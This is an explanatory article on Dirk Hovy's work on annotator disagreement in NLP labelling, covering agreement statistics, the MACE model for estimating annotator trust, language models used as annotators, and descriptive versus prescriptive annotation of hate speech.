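# Dirk Hovy on annotator disagreement, subjectivity and perspectivism in NLP data

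## How text is labelled, and what happens when annotators disagree

Annotator disagreement occurs when annotators, the people who label text, give the same text different labels. It matters in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, because many of those programs learn from these labels. A hate speech filter, for example, learns from posts that annotators have marked "hateful" or "not hateful". Researchers long treated disagreements as noise and tried to remove them. Since the early 2010s, a growing number have argued that some of the disagreement is information about either the text or the people reading it.

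Dirk Hovy is a professor of computing sciences at Bocconi University in Milan, where Hovy heads the MilaNLP lab and, according to the Times Higher Education profile *Dirk Hovy*, is also dean for digital transformation and AI. In 2020 the European Research Council awarded Hovy a Starting Grant, worth 1.5 million euros according to Hovy's *Curriculum Vitae*, for a project on building demographic factors such as age and gender into language technology. Hovy has studied annotator disagreement since 2013 with a changing group of co-authors, and the grant helped fund the later work. They ask how much of the difference between annotators' labels comes from mistakes, and what researchers should do with the rest.

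### From several labels to one

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. To build one, researchers collect thousands of texts, each labelled with the right category. The program turns each text into numbers and computes a probability for every label, say 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "not hateful". A training procedure compares these probabilities with the text's label. If the label is "hateful", the procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal weights so that "hateful" would get a probability a little above 0.6 for the same text next time. After many passes through the texts, the weights usually give sensible probabilities for new texts too. Researchers check this by counting how often the classifier's most probable label matches the existing label on texts they held back from training.

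Labels are used both to train a classifier and to test it. If the labels are biased, the classifier learns the bias and scores well on the test for reproducing it.

In NLP, a text's gold label is the single label that researchers treat as correct. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a position paper that Hovy co-wrote, describes the usual way of making one. Researchers write instructions meant to produce as much agreement as possible, and several people label each text. The researchers then settle the remaining conflicts by hand or by aggregation, which combines the labels into one using a statistical model or a rule, the simplest being majority vote.

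The annotators are often crowd workers, who do small tasks for small payments through a website. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, point out that crowd workers are cheaper than trained experts and may come from more varied backgrounds, but are much harder to train and may not want what the researchers want. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, report a project in which 177 workers on the platform Crowdflower labelled the words of Twitter posts by part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The workers earned five US cents for every ten items, and had to get four test items right before any of their answers counted. Each word received five labels, and the majority vote matched the experts' label 79.54% of the time. Filtering the answers through a dictionary and replacing the vote with a statistical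 model of the annotators raised that only to 80.58%.

Taking a majority vote can make labels more accurate. If five annotators each have an 80% chance of choosing the correct label, the majority is right about 94% of the time, assuming that a correct label exists and that the annotators make mistakes independently. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a correct label exists for a question such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for one such as whether a comment is toxic.

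Suppose 60% of people consider a post hateful and the rest do not. Five people drawn at random will have a majority for "hateful" about 68% of the time and for "not hateful" otherwise, so the gold label depends on which five people happened to take the job. Ordinary training then treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous vote. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators behind each label, are one way around this. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), adds that non-experts may outvote experts on difficult tasks.

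### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how often their annotators gave the same label, a quantity they call inter-annotator agreement. A raw percentage can flatter the data. If hateful posts are rare, two annotators who answer "not hateful" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither of them reads a word. The common correction is a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

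Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Take two annotators, A and B, who label 1,000 posts. Each marks 10% of them hateful, and they agree on 91%. Only one set of counts fits that description:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 55 | 45 | 100 |
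| A: not hateful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the annotators labelled posts at random at the same rates, both would say "hateful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which means the annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table also shows weaker agreement than the 91% suggests, since B found only 55 of the 100 posts that A found hateful to be hateful. If each annotator had marked half the posts hateful, the same 91% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

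Basile and colleagues note that researchers typically treat high agreement as a proxy for good data. But kappa depends on more than the texts. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), which Hovy also co-authored, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators, with different instructions for each group. The groups' agreement was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups.

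High agreement can also mislead, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree with one another. Hovy and Prabhumoye cite research in which annotators mistook harmless banter for hate speech because they did not know how the speakers talk among themselves. If every annotator on a panel made this mistake, their kappa could be high even though the labels were wrong.

### Why annotators disagree

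The simplest cause of disagreement is error or carelessness. An annotator might skim for the word "hate" and mark "I hate Mondays" as hateful, hit the wrong button, or rush because the job pays by the item. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators were inconsistent with themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that may come from wavering over hard cases rather than carelessness, but the rate is high enough that a disagreement between annotators may not reflect different views.

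Even a careful annotator can't remove ambiguity in the text. Hovy and Prabhumoye's example is the phrase "social media". Someone who reads it as a fixed compound will label "social" a noun, while someone who reads it as an ordinary description will label it an adjective. Both have a linguistic reason for their choice. Similar cases are common in conversation. In Plank's example, the question "Everything ok?" gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which an annotator sorting replies into yes and no could reasonably label either way.

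In 2014, Plank and colleagues tried to find out how much disagreement over parts of speech comes from such cases. They had people with linguistics degrees label newspaper text, Twitter posts and transcribed speech, using twelve word classes and no guidelines for the hard cases. Annotators disagreed over largely the same pairs of classes in all three kinds of text, with rank correlations between the patterns of disagreement ranging from 0.64 to 0.87. The researchers took this as a sign of ambiguity rather than random error. On its own, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because common word classes would also contain more random errors in every kind of text.

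The follow-up is better evidence. Plank and colleagues searched the newspaper text for identical strings of words in which the same word had received different labels, and asked three annotators with doctorates in linguistics whether each label was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicts involved a real error, which came to less than 2% of all the labels. They also asked nine linguistics faculty members for their preferred analysis of ten of the hard cases, and the faculty members disagreed on eight.

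"Plausible" is a fairly generous test, and the figure comes from newspaper text, not from the work of crowd workers paid half a cent an item, who would probably make more plain errors. Still, even in parts of speech, one of the driest subjects in NLP, most of the disagreements in this sample had a reasonable argument on each side.

Two annotators can read a post carefully, understand it in the same way and still label it differently because their beliefs differ. If a post mocks the doctrines of a religion, one annotator may think it attacks the believers and is hateful, while another thinks it is acceptable to mock doctrines. Röttger and colleagues hold that for hate speech some beliefs are more widely accepted than others, but no single objective truth exists. Such beliefs vary partly by social group. They cite research in which people who identify as LGBTQ+, and young adults, were more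 likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Basile and colleagues caution that age, gender, education and cultural background explain only part of the difference between individuals.

In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. An annotator who mistakes banter for abuse has misunderstood the speaker, but the error comes from social background and will recur in the same direction every time, much as a belief would. Vague instructions also make the causes harder to distinguish, because each annotator then uses their own definition.

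### Why kappa cannot settle the cause

The two annotators could have disagreed about the 90 posts in the table for different reasons. They may share the same idea of hate speech, and all 90 posts may be plainly harmless, but each annotator was tired and wrongly marked 45 of them as hate speech. The posts may be sarcastic replies taken out of their threads, so that each annotator had to guess at the missing context. Or both may have read every post with care, but only A counts attacks on religions as hate speech and only B counts attacks on nationalities. Kappa is 0.5 in every case because it depends only on the table's four counts, which are the same each time.

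The right response depends on why annotators disagree. If they are tired, more labels per post or better screening will help. If posts have been separated from their threads, they need the threads restored or a scheme that allows more than one label. If annotators hold different beliefs, extra care will not resolve the disagreement, and the dataset's creators have to decide whether to record the different beliefs or have annotators apply one consistently. Röttger and colleagues call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Until the creators decide, a low kappa is hard to interpret. Röttger and colleagues argue that if the instructions invite annotators to give their own opinions, agreement statistics can at best show how subjective the task is, not how well anyone did it.

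Finding the cause of a disagreement takes evidence from outside the table. Researchers can ask the same annotators again some weeks later, since annotators should repeat a label they firmly believe in but are unlikely to make the same random slip twice. Experts can also review the conflicts, as in the 2014 study. Automating that review proved difficult. Plank and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate errors from debatable cases, using a set with equal numbers of each, and reached about 70% on F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. Because real errors were so rare, they concluded that the effort was often not worthwhile.

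Some researchers have dropped disputed texts. Plank objects that this wastes data, and cites a study in which training only on high-agreement examples could make a classifier worse. Dropping them would also discard a good deal of the preference data now used to train chatbots, in which annotators judge which of a language model's answers is better. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two such datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

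Plank's 2022 paper proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels that reflect ambiguity or opinion rather than error. Plank chose "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be right. Perspectivism, which goes a step further, is the view that researchers should keep annotators' differing labels and use them to both train and test models.

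Neither idea helps with crowd workers who click at random to collect the fee. Their labels look like real disagreement, so anyone who wants to preserve real disagreement has to identify the random labels first. In 2013, Hovy and three co-authors addressed this problem with MACE, a model that estimates which annotators to trust.

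## MACE: estimating which annotators to trust

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) presented Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. It estimates which annotators to trust and which labels are correct at the same time, using only the annotators' labels. Researchers could find the trustworthy annotators by checking everyone's answers against the correct labels, or work out the correct labels from the trustworthy annotators' answers, but at the start of a crowdsourcing project they usually know neither.

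Hovy and his colleagues had in mind crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who answer without reading, and called them spammers. A common trick is to click the same option every time, often the first. If three of the five annotators on a text always click the first option, it will win the majority vote, whatever the text. Researchers can easily spot someone who never varies their answer, but someone who clicks at random is harder to catch.

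### The model

MACE is a generative model, meaning a description of how the data could have come about, with some hidden parts that a program infers from the data. In MACE, the hidden parts are each text's true label and whether each annotator was guessing. A label comes about like this:

1. The text has a true label. Before anyone answers, every label is equally likely to be the true one.
2. Each annotator either guesses or doesn't, as if by tossing a weighted coin. The probability that annotator *j* doesn't guess is $\theta_j$, the annotator's competence or trust score.
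3. An annotator who doesn't guess gives the true label.
4. An annotator who guesses picks a label out of habit. The habit, $\xi_j$, is a list of probabilities, one for each label. Someone who always clicks "yes" when guessing has $\xi_j(\text{yes}) = 1$.

Together, these steps give the probability that annotator *j* answers *a* when the truth is *t*:

$$P(a \mid t) = \theta_j\,[a = t] + (1 - \theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

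Here $[a = t]$ is 1 if the answer matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't. A guess can be right by luck, so an annotator's accuracy can be higher than their trust score. An annotator with a trust score of 0.8 who guesses evenly between two labels is right 90% of the time.

The model assumes that annotators who try never make mistakes, that all texts are equally difficult, and that an annotator who guesses does so in the same way on every text. Hovy and colleagues concede that real workers on Mechanical Turk do not behave this way. They kept the model simple because a model with many parameters can easily fit coincidences in the data when there are no correct labels to check against.

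### How one annotator can outweigh two

Suppose three annotators decide whether a post is hateful. A has a trust score of 0.9 and guesses evenly, and answers "no". B and C each have a trust score of 0.2 and choose "yes" in 90% of their guesses, and both answer "yes". The majority vote is "yes". The formula gives these probabilities for the three answers:

| | If the truth is "yes" | If the truth is "no" |
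|---|---|---|
| A answers "no" | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| B answers "yes" | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| C answers "yes" | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All three (product) | 0.042 | 0.492 |

Both labels were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the true label is "no" is 0.492 / (0.492 + 0.042), or about 0.92. A's answer is 19 times as likely if the true label is "no" than if it is "yes". B's answer is only about 1.3 times as likely if the true label is "yes" than if it is "no", because B would probably have clicked "yes" anyway. If B had answered "no", that answer would have been 3.5 times as likely under a true label of "no", so the model would have given it more weight.

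### Learning the trust scores

MACE learns the trust scores by expectation maximisation (EM), which starts with random values for these scores and for the annotators' guessing habits, then alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, the program treats its current estimates of the annotators' trust scores and guessing habits as correct. It calculates the probability that each label is the true one, as in the example, and then the probability that each annotator was guessing. If A was not guessing, the true label must be "no", which has a probability of 0.92. But A could also have guessed "no" correctly, so the probability that A was not guessing is lower, about 0.87. For B and C, it is about 0.02.

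In the maximisation step, the program uses these probabilities to update each annotator's trust score and habit. A's new trust score is the average probability that A was not guessing, taken over all the texts A labelled, with a little smoothing. A's new habit comes from how often A used each label, weighting each answer by the probability that it was a guess. The program then repeats the expectation step. Because EM can settle on a poor solution, Hovy and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points, for 50 rounds each, and kept the run under which the observed labels were most probable.

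This works without any correct labels because people who read the same texts carefully agree more often than independent guessers would. In the model, the only explanation for such agreement is that they are all reporting the truth.

Most of the annotators were good, but plain EM spread their trust scores fairly evenly. To correct this, Hovy and colleagues added a Bayesian variant with priors, which are assumptions that enough data can override. They assumed that most annotators either try or don't care, with few in between, so the prior on trust is a U-shaped Beta distribution, with both parameters set to 0.5, that favours scores near 0 and 1. A second prior pulls the estimates of how annotators guess towards choosing each label equally often.

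### Tests on crowdsourced labels

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three existing Mechanical Turk datasets that experts had also labeled. The workers had judged whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. To check whether the trust scores identified the reliable workers, the researchers correlated them with each worker's accuracy against the expert labels. They also correlated that accuracy with each worker's average agreement with the others.

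| | Sentence follows | Order of events | Word sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 800 | 462 | 177 |
| Annotators | 164 | 76 | 34 |
| *Correlation with true accuracy* | | | |
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, plain EM | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE, Bayesian | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Share of labels correct* | | | |
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| MACE, either variant | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
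| Bayesian, least certain 10% left out | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, least certain 25% left out | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The trust scores did well, and the Bayesian variant was the only method to do well on all three tasks. Hovy and colleagues also argued against screening annotators by agreement, because removing the person who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, however good that person's work was, and there is no natural point to stop. MACE instead keeps everyone and weights their answers differently.

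The gains in label accuracy were much smaller. The three-point gain on the sentence task amounts to about 24 of 800 texts, and the one-point gain on the order of events amounts to about five texts. Accuracy on word senses did not improve, because nearly all the annotators were almost always right.

Leaving out uncertain texts raised accuracy more. MACE gives a probability for every label, so researchers can leave a text unlabeled if no label is clearly the most probable. Requiring a larger majority also raised accuracy, but by less, and it excluded more texts. Both methods remove disputed texts from the dataset, which is the waste that Plank objected to.

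To test MACE on worse annotators, Hovy and colleagues simulated panels of 20 people, with zero to ten good annotators who were right 95% of the time. The rest were spammers who either clicked at random or always chose the first label. MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority voting did to recover the correct labels. It performed better with random clickers than with people who always chose the first label, presumably because people who always choose the same label agree with one another. When most of the panel were spammers, the Bayesian variant did worse than plain EM. Hovy and colleagues attributed this to priors that did not fit such a panel and suggested choosing different ones.

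Researchers who already know the correct labels for a few texts can also fix those labels in the model. For those texts, the model then adjusts only the trust scores. This raised accuracy further, and MACE made better use of the known labels than majority voting did, especially when there were few of them.

### How much MACE adds to a vote

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues including Hovy, tested MACE against five other statistical models. On word senses and the order of events, all six labelled about equally well, and majority voting matched MACE or came within a point of it. On the sentence task, MACE again scored 0.93 and voting 0.90.

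They found a larger difference in data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label, for example, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers back to something already mentioned. A few good players had done most of the labelling, and many weaker players had done the rest. Majority voting was right 88% of the time and MACE 93%. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates how often each annotator confuses each label with each of the others, did best, at 94%.

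The game also had seven players who had admitted to spamming. Paun and colleagues examined one who had almost always answered that the phrase introduced something new. MACE gave this player a trust score of 0.00 and a 99% probability of choosing that label when guessing, while a well-established player got a trust score of 0.92. Accuracy alone would not have separated spammers from good players as cleanly. Because "new" is such a common label, the most accurate spammers were right about 74% of the time, compared with only about 59% for the weakest of the established players.

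A similar pattern appears across text, images and music in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), which compared the F1 scores of aggregation methods on six datasets. MACE scored 0.798 against 0.694 for majority voting on music genres, where annotators varied widely in accuracy, and 0.916 against 0.889 on film reviews. On the other four datasets, the two methods differed by about 0.01 or less. One of these had about 51 labels per image, from people who were right 95% of the time on average, so voting already scored 0.993.

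Poor annotators do not guarantee that MACE will improve much on voting, though. In a dataset of lookalike animals, the average annotator was right only 66% of the time, but MACE improved on voting by just 0.011, compared with 0.031 for the Dawid and Skene model. MACE assumes that an annotator's guesses do not depend on the true label, so it cannot represent someone who mistakes one species for its lookalike every time.

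### Language models as annotators

A decade after MACE appeared, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy replaced the human annotators with four language models (Flan-T5, Flan-UL2, T0 and Tk-Instruct) in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023). The models labelled customer reviews and Twitter posts for sentiment, topic, hate speech, and the writer's age and gender. The texts were in four languages, which gave 14 combinations of task and language.

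MACE scored higher than majority voting in all 14, and in six of them no other method or single model scored higher. Its trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the models' actual performance, so a researcher could have used them to tell fairly well which model was good at which task without any correct labels. The labels themselves were mediocre. On the reviews, classifiers trained on labelled data beat the best of these results by an average of 10.5 F1 points.

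Those four models are long out of date, but the study's warning that aggregation cannot protect against widespread biases still applies. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) gives the statistical reason. MACE and its relatives assume that annotators err independently, but the errors of language models that share training data are correlated. If three of four models have learned the same bias, MACE will tend to treat their shared answer as correct and lower the fourth model's trust score, even though the fourth model is right.

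### What happens to a sincere dissenter

The same can happen to a person. Take a task with two labels, suppose that guesses are even, and hold fixed the labels that MACE has inferred to be true. An annotator with trust score $\theta$ then matches the inferred truth at the rate

$$m = \theta + \frac{1 - \theta}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = 2m - 1$$

MACE assumes that annotators give a label other than the true one only when they are guessing, so it counts sincere disagreement as guessing. For example, an annotator who reads every post carefully but has a narrower idea of hate speech than the rest of the panel might differ from the inferred truth on 30% of the posts. Their matching rate is 0.7, so their trust score is 2(0.7) − 1 = 0.4. An annotator who ignores 60% of the posts and tosses a coin for those also matches 70% of the time and gets the same score.

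A low score reduces the dissenter's influence. In the earlier example, A's answer changed the odds by a factor of 19. The dissenter's answer changes them by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, so it would take four such dissenters to outweigh one A. The score also depends on who else is on the panel. If most of the panel held the narrower idea of hate speech, MACE would infer their view as the truth and give the low scores to those with the broader idea.

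In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this situation with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. The groups disagreed on some texts. As the number of these texts grew, MACE still recovered the majority's opinions but missed more and more of the minority's. Majority voting and three other models had the same problem. NUTMEG, which is MACE with a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its trust scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' simulated reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

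The simulation favours NUTMEG, because Ivey and colleagues built it on NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. To use NUTMEG, researchers also have to know or infer which group each annotator belongs to. On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than those trained on MACE's, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

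Evidence about real spammers is scarce because researchers usually discard their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation*, but only two were usable. One contained safety ratings by 123 annotators, including 19 known spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 known spammers. Fleisig and colleagues removed the annotators with the lowest MACE scores and checked who those annotators were.

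On the safety ratings, removing annotators this way separated spammers from genuine annotators better than removing nobody, as long as Fleisig and colleagues removed fewer than about 10% of the annotators. It worked best when they removed 2 to 4%. On the survey, it never beat removing nobody. Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so they were less random than the genuine annotators. Once more than about 5% of the annotators had been removed, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

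This is a harsh test of MACE, because Hovy and colleagues recommended weighting annotators rather than discarding them, and a survey of personal opinions has no true answers. But researchers do use the scores to filter out annotators, and these results suggest that they should remove very few people on subjective tasks.

MACE's probabilities are also easy to misread as a measure of divided opinion. The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses them as one of four ways to make soft labels. In the example with A, B and C, a soft label based on the votes would be 67% "yes". MACE gives 8%, which is the probability it assigns to "yes" being the one true answer and a poor measure of how the annotators split.

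How much this matters depends on how often annotators sincerely disagree. In the 2014 part-of-speech study, linguists judged only about a fifth of the conflicting labels to be errors. For instance, "his" in "Noam likes his car" can be a determiner (like "the") or a pronoun. An annotator who always calls it a pronoun is following a consistent analysis, but if the inferred truth is "determiner", MACE counts each of those labels as a guess.

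Plank and colleagues used MACE on their crowd workers' labels, but it did little better than the majority vote. The workers' disagreements partly matched the linguists', with a rank correlation of 0.49 for newspaper text. Some of what MACE modeled as guessing was therefore probably the same disagreement the linguists had. Plank and colleagues described the aim of such models as "orthogonal" to their own, because they wanted to keep the disagreement and the models reduce several labels to one. Hovy co-wrote both papers, a year apart. MACE remains useful for datasets whose creators want a single answer for each text.

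## Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues argue that whether a dataset should have a single answer for each text depends on its intended use. A researcher studying how people's beliefs about hate speech differ should ask annotators for their own opinions and keep every label. An engineer at a social media company who needs a classifier to apply the company's content policy consistently should have annotators follow that policy, even where they disagree with it.

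The researcher's approach is descriptive and the engineer's is prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues borrowed the terms partly from linguistics, where descriptive work studies how people use language and prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should. They consider neither approach better, but they criticize datasets whose creators never chose between them. If annotators get a vague definition and fill the gaps with their own opinions, the labels make a poor survey of opinion, because some are opinions and others are attempts to follow the definition. The labels are also a poor basis for enforcing a policy, because no single policy produced them.

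Later work sometimes describes the distinction differently. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) presents the prescriptive approach as assuming a single correct label. Röttger and colleagues make the weaker claim that the company's policy is one of several valid beliefs, and that a label is correct only in the sense that it follows the policy.

### Surveying what annotators believe

Descriptive labels show where people agree as well as where they differ. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. A company could also estimate how many users would accept a classifier's decision by comparing it with the spread of labels.

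Like any survey, descriptive annotation needs a suitable sample. The creators have to decide whose beliefs they want, and then find enough of those people for every text. Röttger and colleagues think this takes dozens of annotators per text, if not hundreds, and a standard calculation supports them. If 60% of a population finds a post hateful and *n* people drawn at random label it, the 95% margin of error on the measured share is roughly

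$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 43 percentage points in either direction with five annotators and just under 10 with 100. One toxicity dataset had labels from 641 people, which brings the margin below 4 points, but the dataset covered only 15 texts.

Adding annotators will not help if they come from the wrong population. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population. Projects also often let one person label as many texts as they like, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

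Descriptive data also have no specified correct answers, so a careless label can look just like an unusual opinion. Most NLP methods are designed for one label per text, but taking a majority vote would throw away the differences the dataset's creators set out to collect.

### Applying one belief

Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. The dataset's creators can then correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. This makes kappa a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which belief the data encode and object to it.

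MACE suits prescriptive data, and Röttger and colleagues list it among the tools for finding annotators' errors in such data. Its assumption that every text has one true label is reasonable there, because the true label is whatever the guidelines require. An annotator whose label breaks the guidelines has made a mistake, even if the label reflects a sincere opinion, so a low trust score is fair. MACE cannot distinguish an annotator's mistake from a fault in the guidelines, so someone who knows the intended meaning of an unclear rule has to check.

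Good guidelines take a lot of work. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Somebody also has to choose which belief to encode, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no say in it. Annotators then need training, and enough time per post to look things up. Some subjectivity remains even then. In one study Röttger and colleagues cite, prompts aimed at racial bias in hate speech labelling reduced the bias but did not remove it.

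### An experiment with three sets of instructions

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 crowd workers each label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. They recruited the workers in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to the three groups, each with ten men and ten women.

| | Descriptive group | Prescriptive group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
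| Question | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Same as the prescriptive group |
| Guidance | None | Detailed guidelines | One-sentence definition |
| Average agreement | 73.9% | 93.7% | 72.5% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The control group had only a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. Annotators in the control group agreed with each other as little as those in the descriptive group, and the posts that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. Changing the question therefore made no noticeable difference. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, and that high agreement comes from detailed guidelines.

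The comparison is slightly confounded because the prescriptive group's prompt also included a sentence instructing annotators to judge objectively and disregard their own feelings, which the control group's prompt lacked. That sentence is unlikely to explain the whole rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but it may have contributed.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in the descriptive group. All three groups came from the same pool of workers and earned the same rate, yet pairs of annotators in the prescriptive group disagreed on only about 6% of the posts. Random clicking should have raised disagreement there too, unless the guidelines also made people more careful.

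The choice of posts probably exaggerated the effect, because every post had already split its three original annotators two to one. A random sample would contain more easy posts, on which people agree without guidelines. The experiment also covered only one task and one set of guidelines. But a smaller pilot with 24 annotators, reported in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), had a similar result. Those who used a definition from Maltese criminal law reached a kappa of 0.54, and those who used a more structured scheme reached 0.69.

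High agreement does not show that the guidelines are right, or even that annotators followed them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) points out that a label such as "hateful" does not record which rule the annotator applied. It proposes showing annotators only the definitions in the guidelines, asking which ones fit the text, and then converting their answers into labels.

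An earlier experiment suggests that the procedure Ruggeri and colleagues propose could make a moderation system stricter than its designers intended. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Some participants said whether features banned by a code were present, without seeing the code, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. Others read the code and judged violations directly. The indirect method produced more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the indirect labels also found more violations than human judges did. These results support the advice to collect labels for the purpose they will serve.

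### Datasets that fit neither approach

Röttger and colleagues also reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They judged four to be moderately or very descriptive and five to be moderately or very prescriptive. The remaining two fitted neither approach. One was a hate speech dataset that Hovy and Zeerak Talat published in 2016. They gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but several called for an opinion, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. The other dataset, which supplied the experiment's Twitter posts, defined hate speech partly by the speaker's perceived intent.

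Two datasets out of 11 are modest support for the claim that NLP researchers have mostly left subjectivity unaddressed, although four more fitted only moderately well. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) are more critical in *Hate Speech Criteria*. They found that most of the datasets they examined were built to train classifiers and so should ideally have been prescriptive, but many used definitions loose enough to let in unintended opinions.

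### Whether guidelines can be complete

No guidelines will cover every post. Khurana and colleagues, whose team included a criminal law scholar, note that even courts struggle to apply hate speech laws consistently. They argue that a clear definition can still limit subjectivity to borderline cases, and they list five things for it to settle:

- which groups can be targets
- whether a socially dominant group can be one
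- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference counts
- what consequences the post might have

The right answers depend on the intended use. For example, a system supporting Belgian law would treat language as a protected characteristic, while one supporting Dutch law would not.

Some gaps in annotation guidelines are easy to close once noticed. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), annotators can label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." as a place or as an organisation, and a rule about city names that stand for governments would settle the choice. But if annotators cannot see who wrote a reclaimed slur, a better rule will not help them label it.

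Dataset creators can also leave a question open on purpose. A researcher might fix four of the five points and let annotators decide which groups can be targets. The dataset would be partly prescriptive and partly descriptive but still have a clear use. Fleisig and colleagues observe that many labelling tasks already mix the two. For example, annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The choice is therefore less binary than Röttger and colleagues present it, though their advice to choose deliberately still applies to each part of the task.

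### When the categories are the problem

After choosing an approach, dataset creators still have to work out how to fix a disagreement. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a task in which annotators sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they promise. Experts had broken three categories down into nine yes-or-no criteria. Five language models applied each criterion to 4,699 sentences, and the researchers looked for two kinds of problems.

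Some criteria were unclear. When at least one model thought a sentence stated a "mandatory requirement", the models split three to two in 38% of cases, perhaps because the criterion did not say whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required. A tighter definition could fix that. The categories also overlapped. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 45% fitted at least two, so annotators could agree on every commitment in a sentence and still choose different labels. For those sentences, annotators need a tie-breaking rule or permission to give several labels.

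Five human experts had the most trouble with the same pair of categories as the models, which suggests that the two categories do overlap. But this was one task, and language models may share habits that people do not have. The method also cannot distinguish an unclear criterion from a legitimate difference of opinion, since both produce split votes. The creators still have to decide which differences to keep, based on the intended use.

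### Whether hate speech is a matter of opinion

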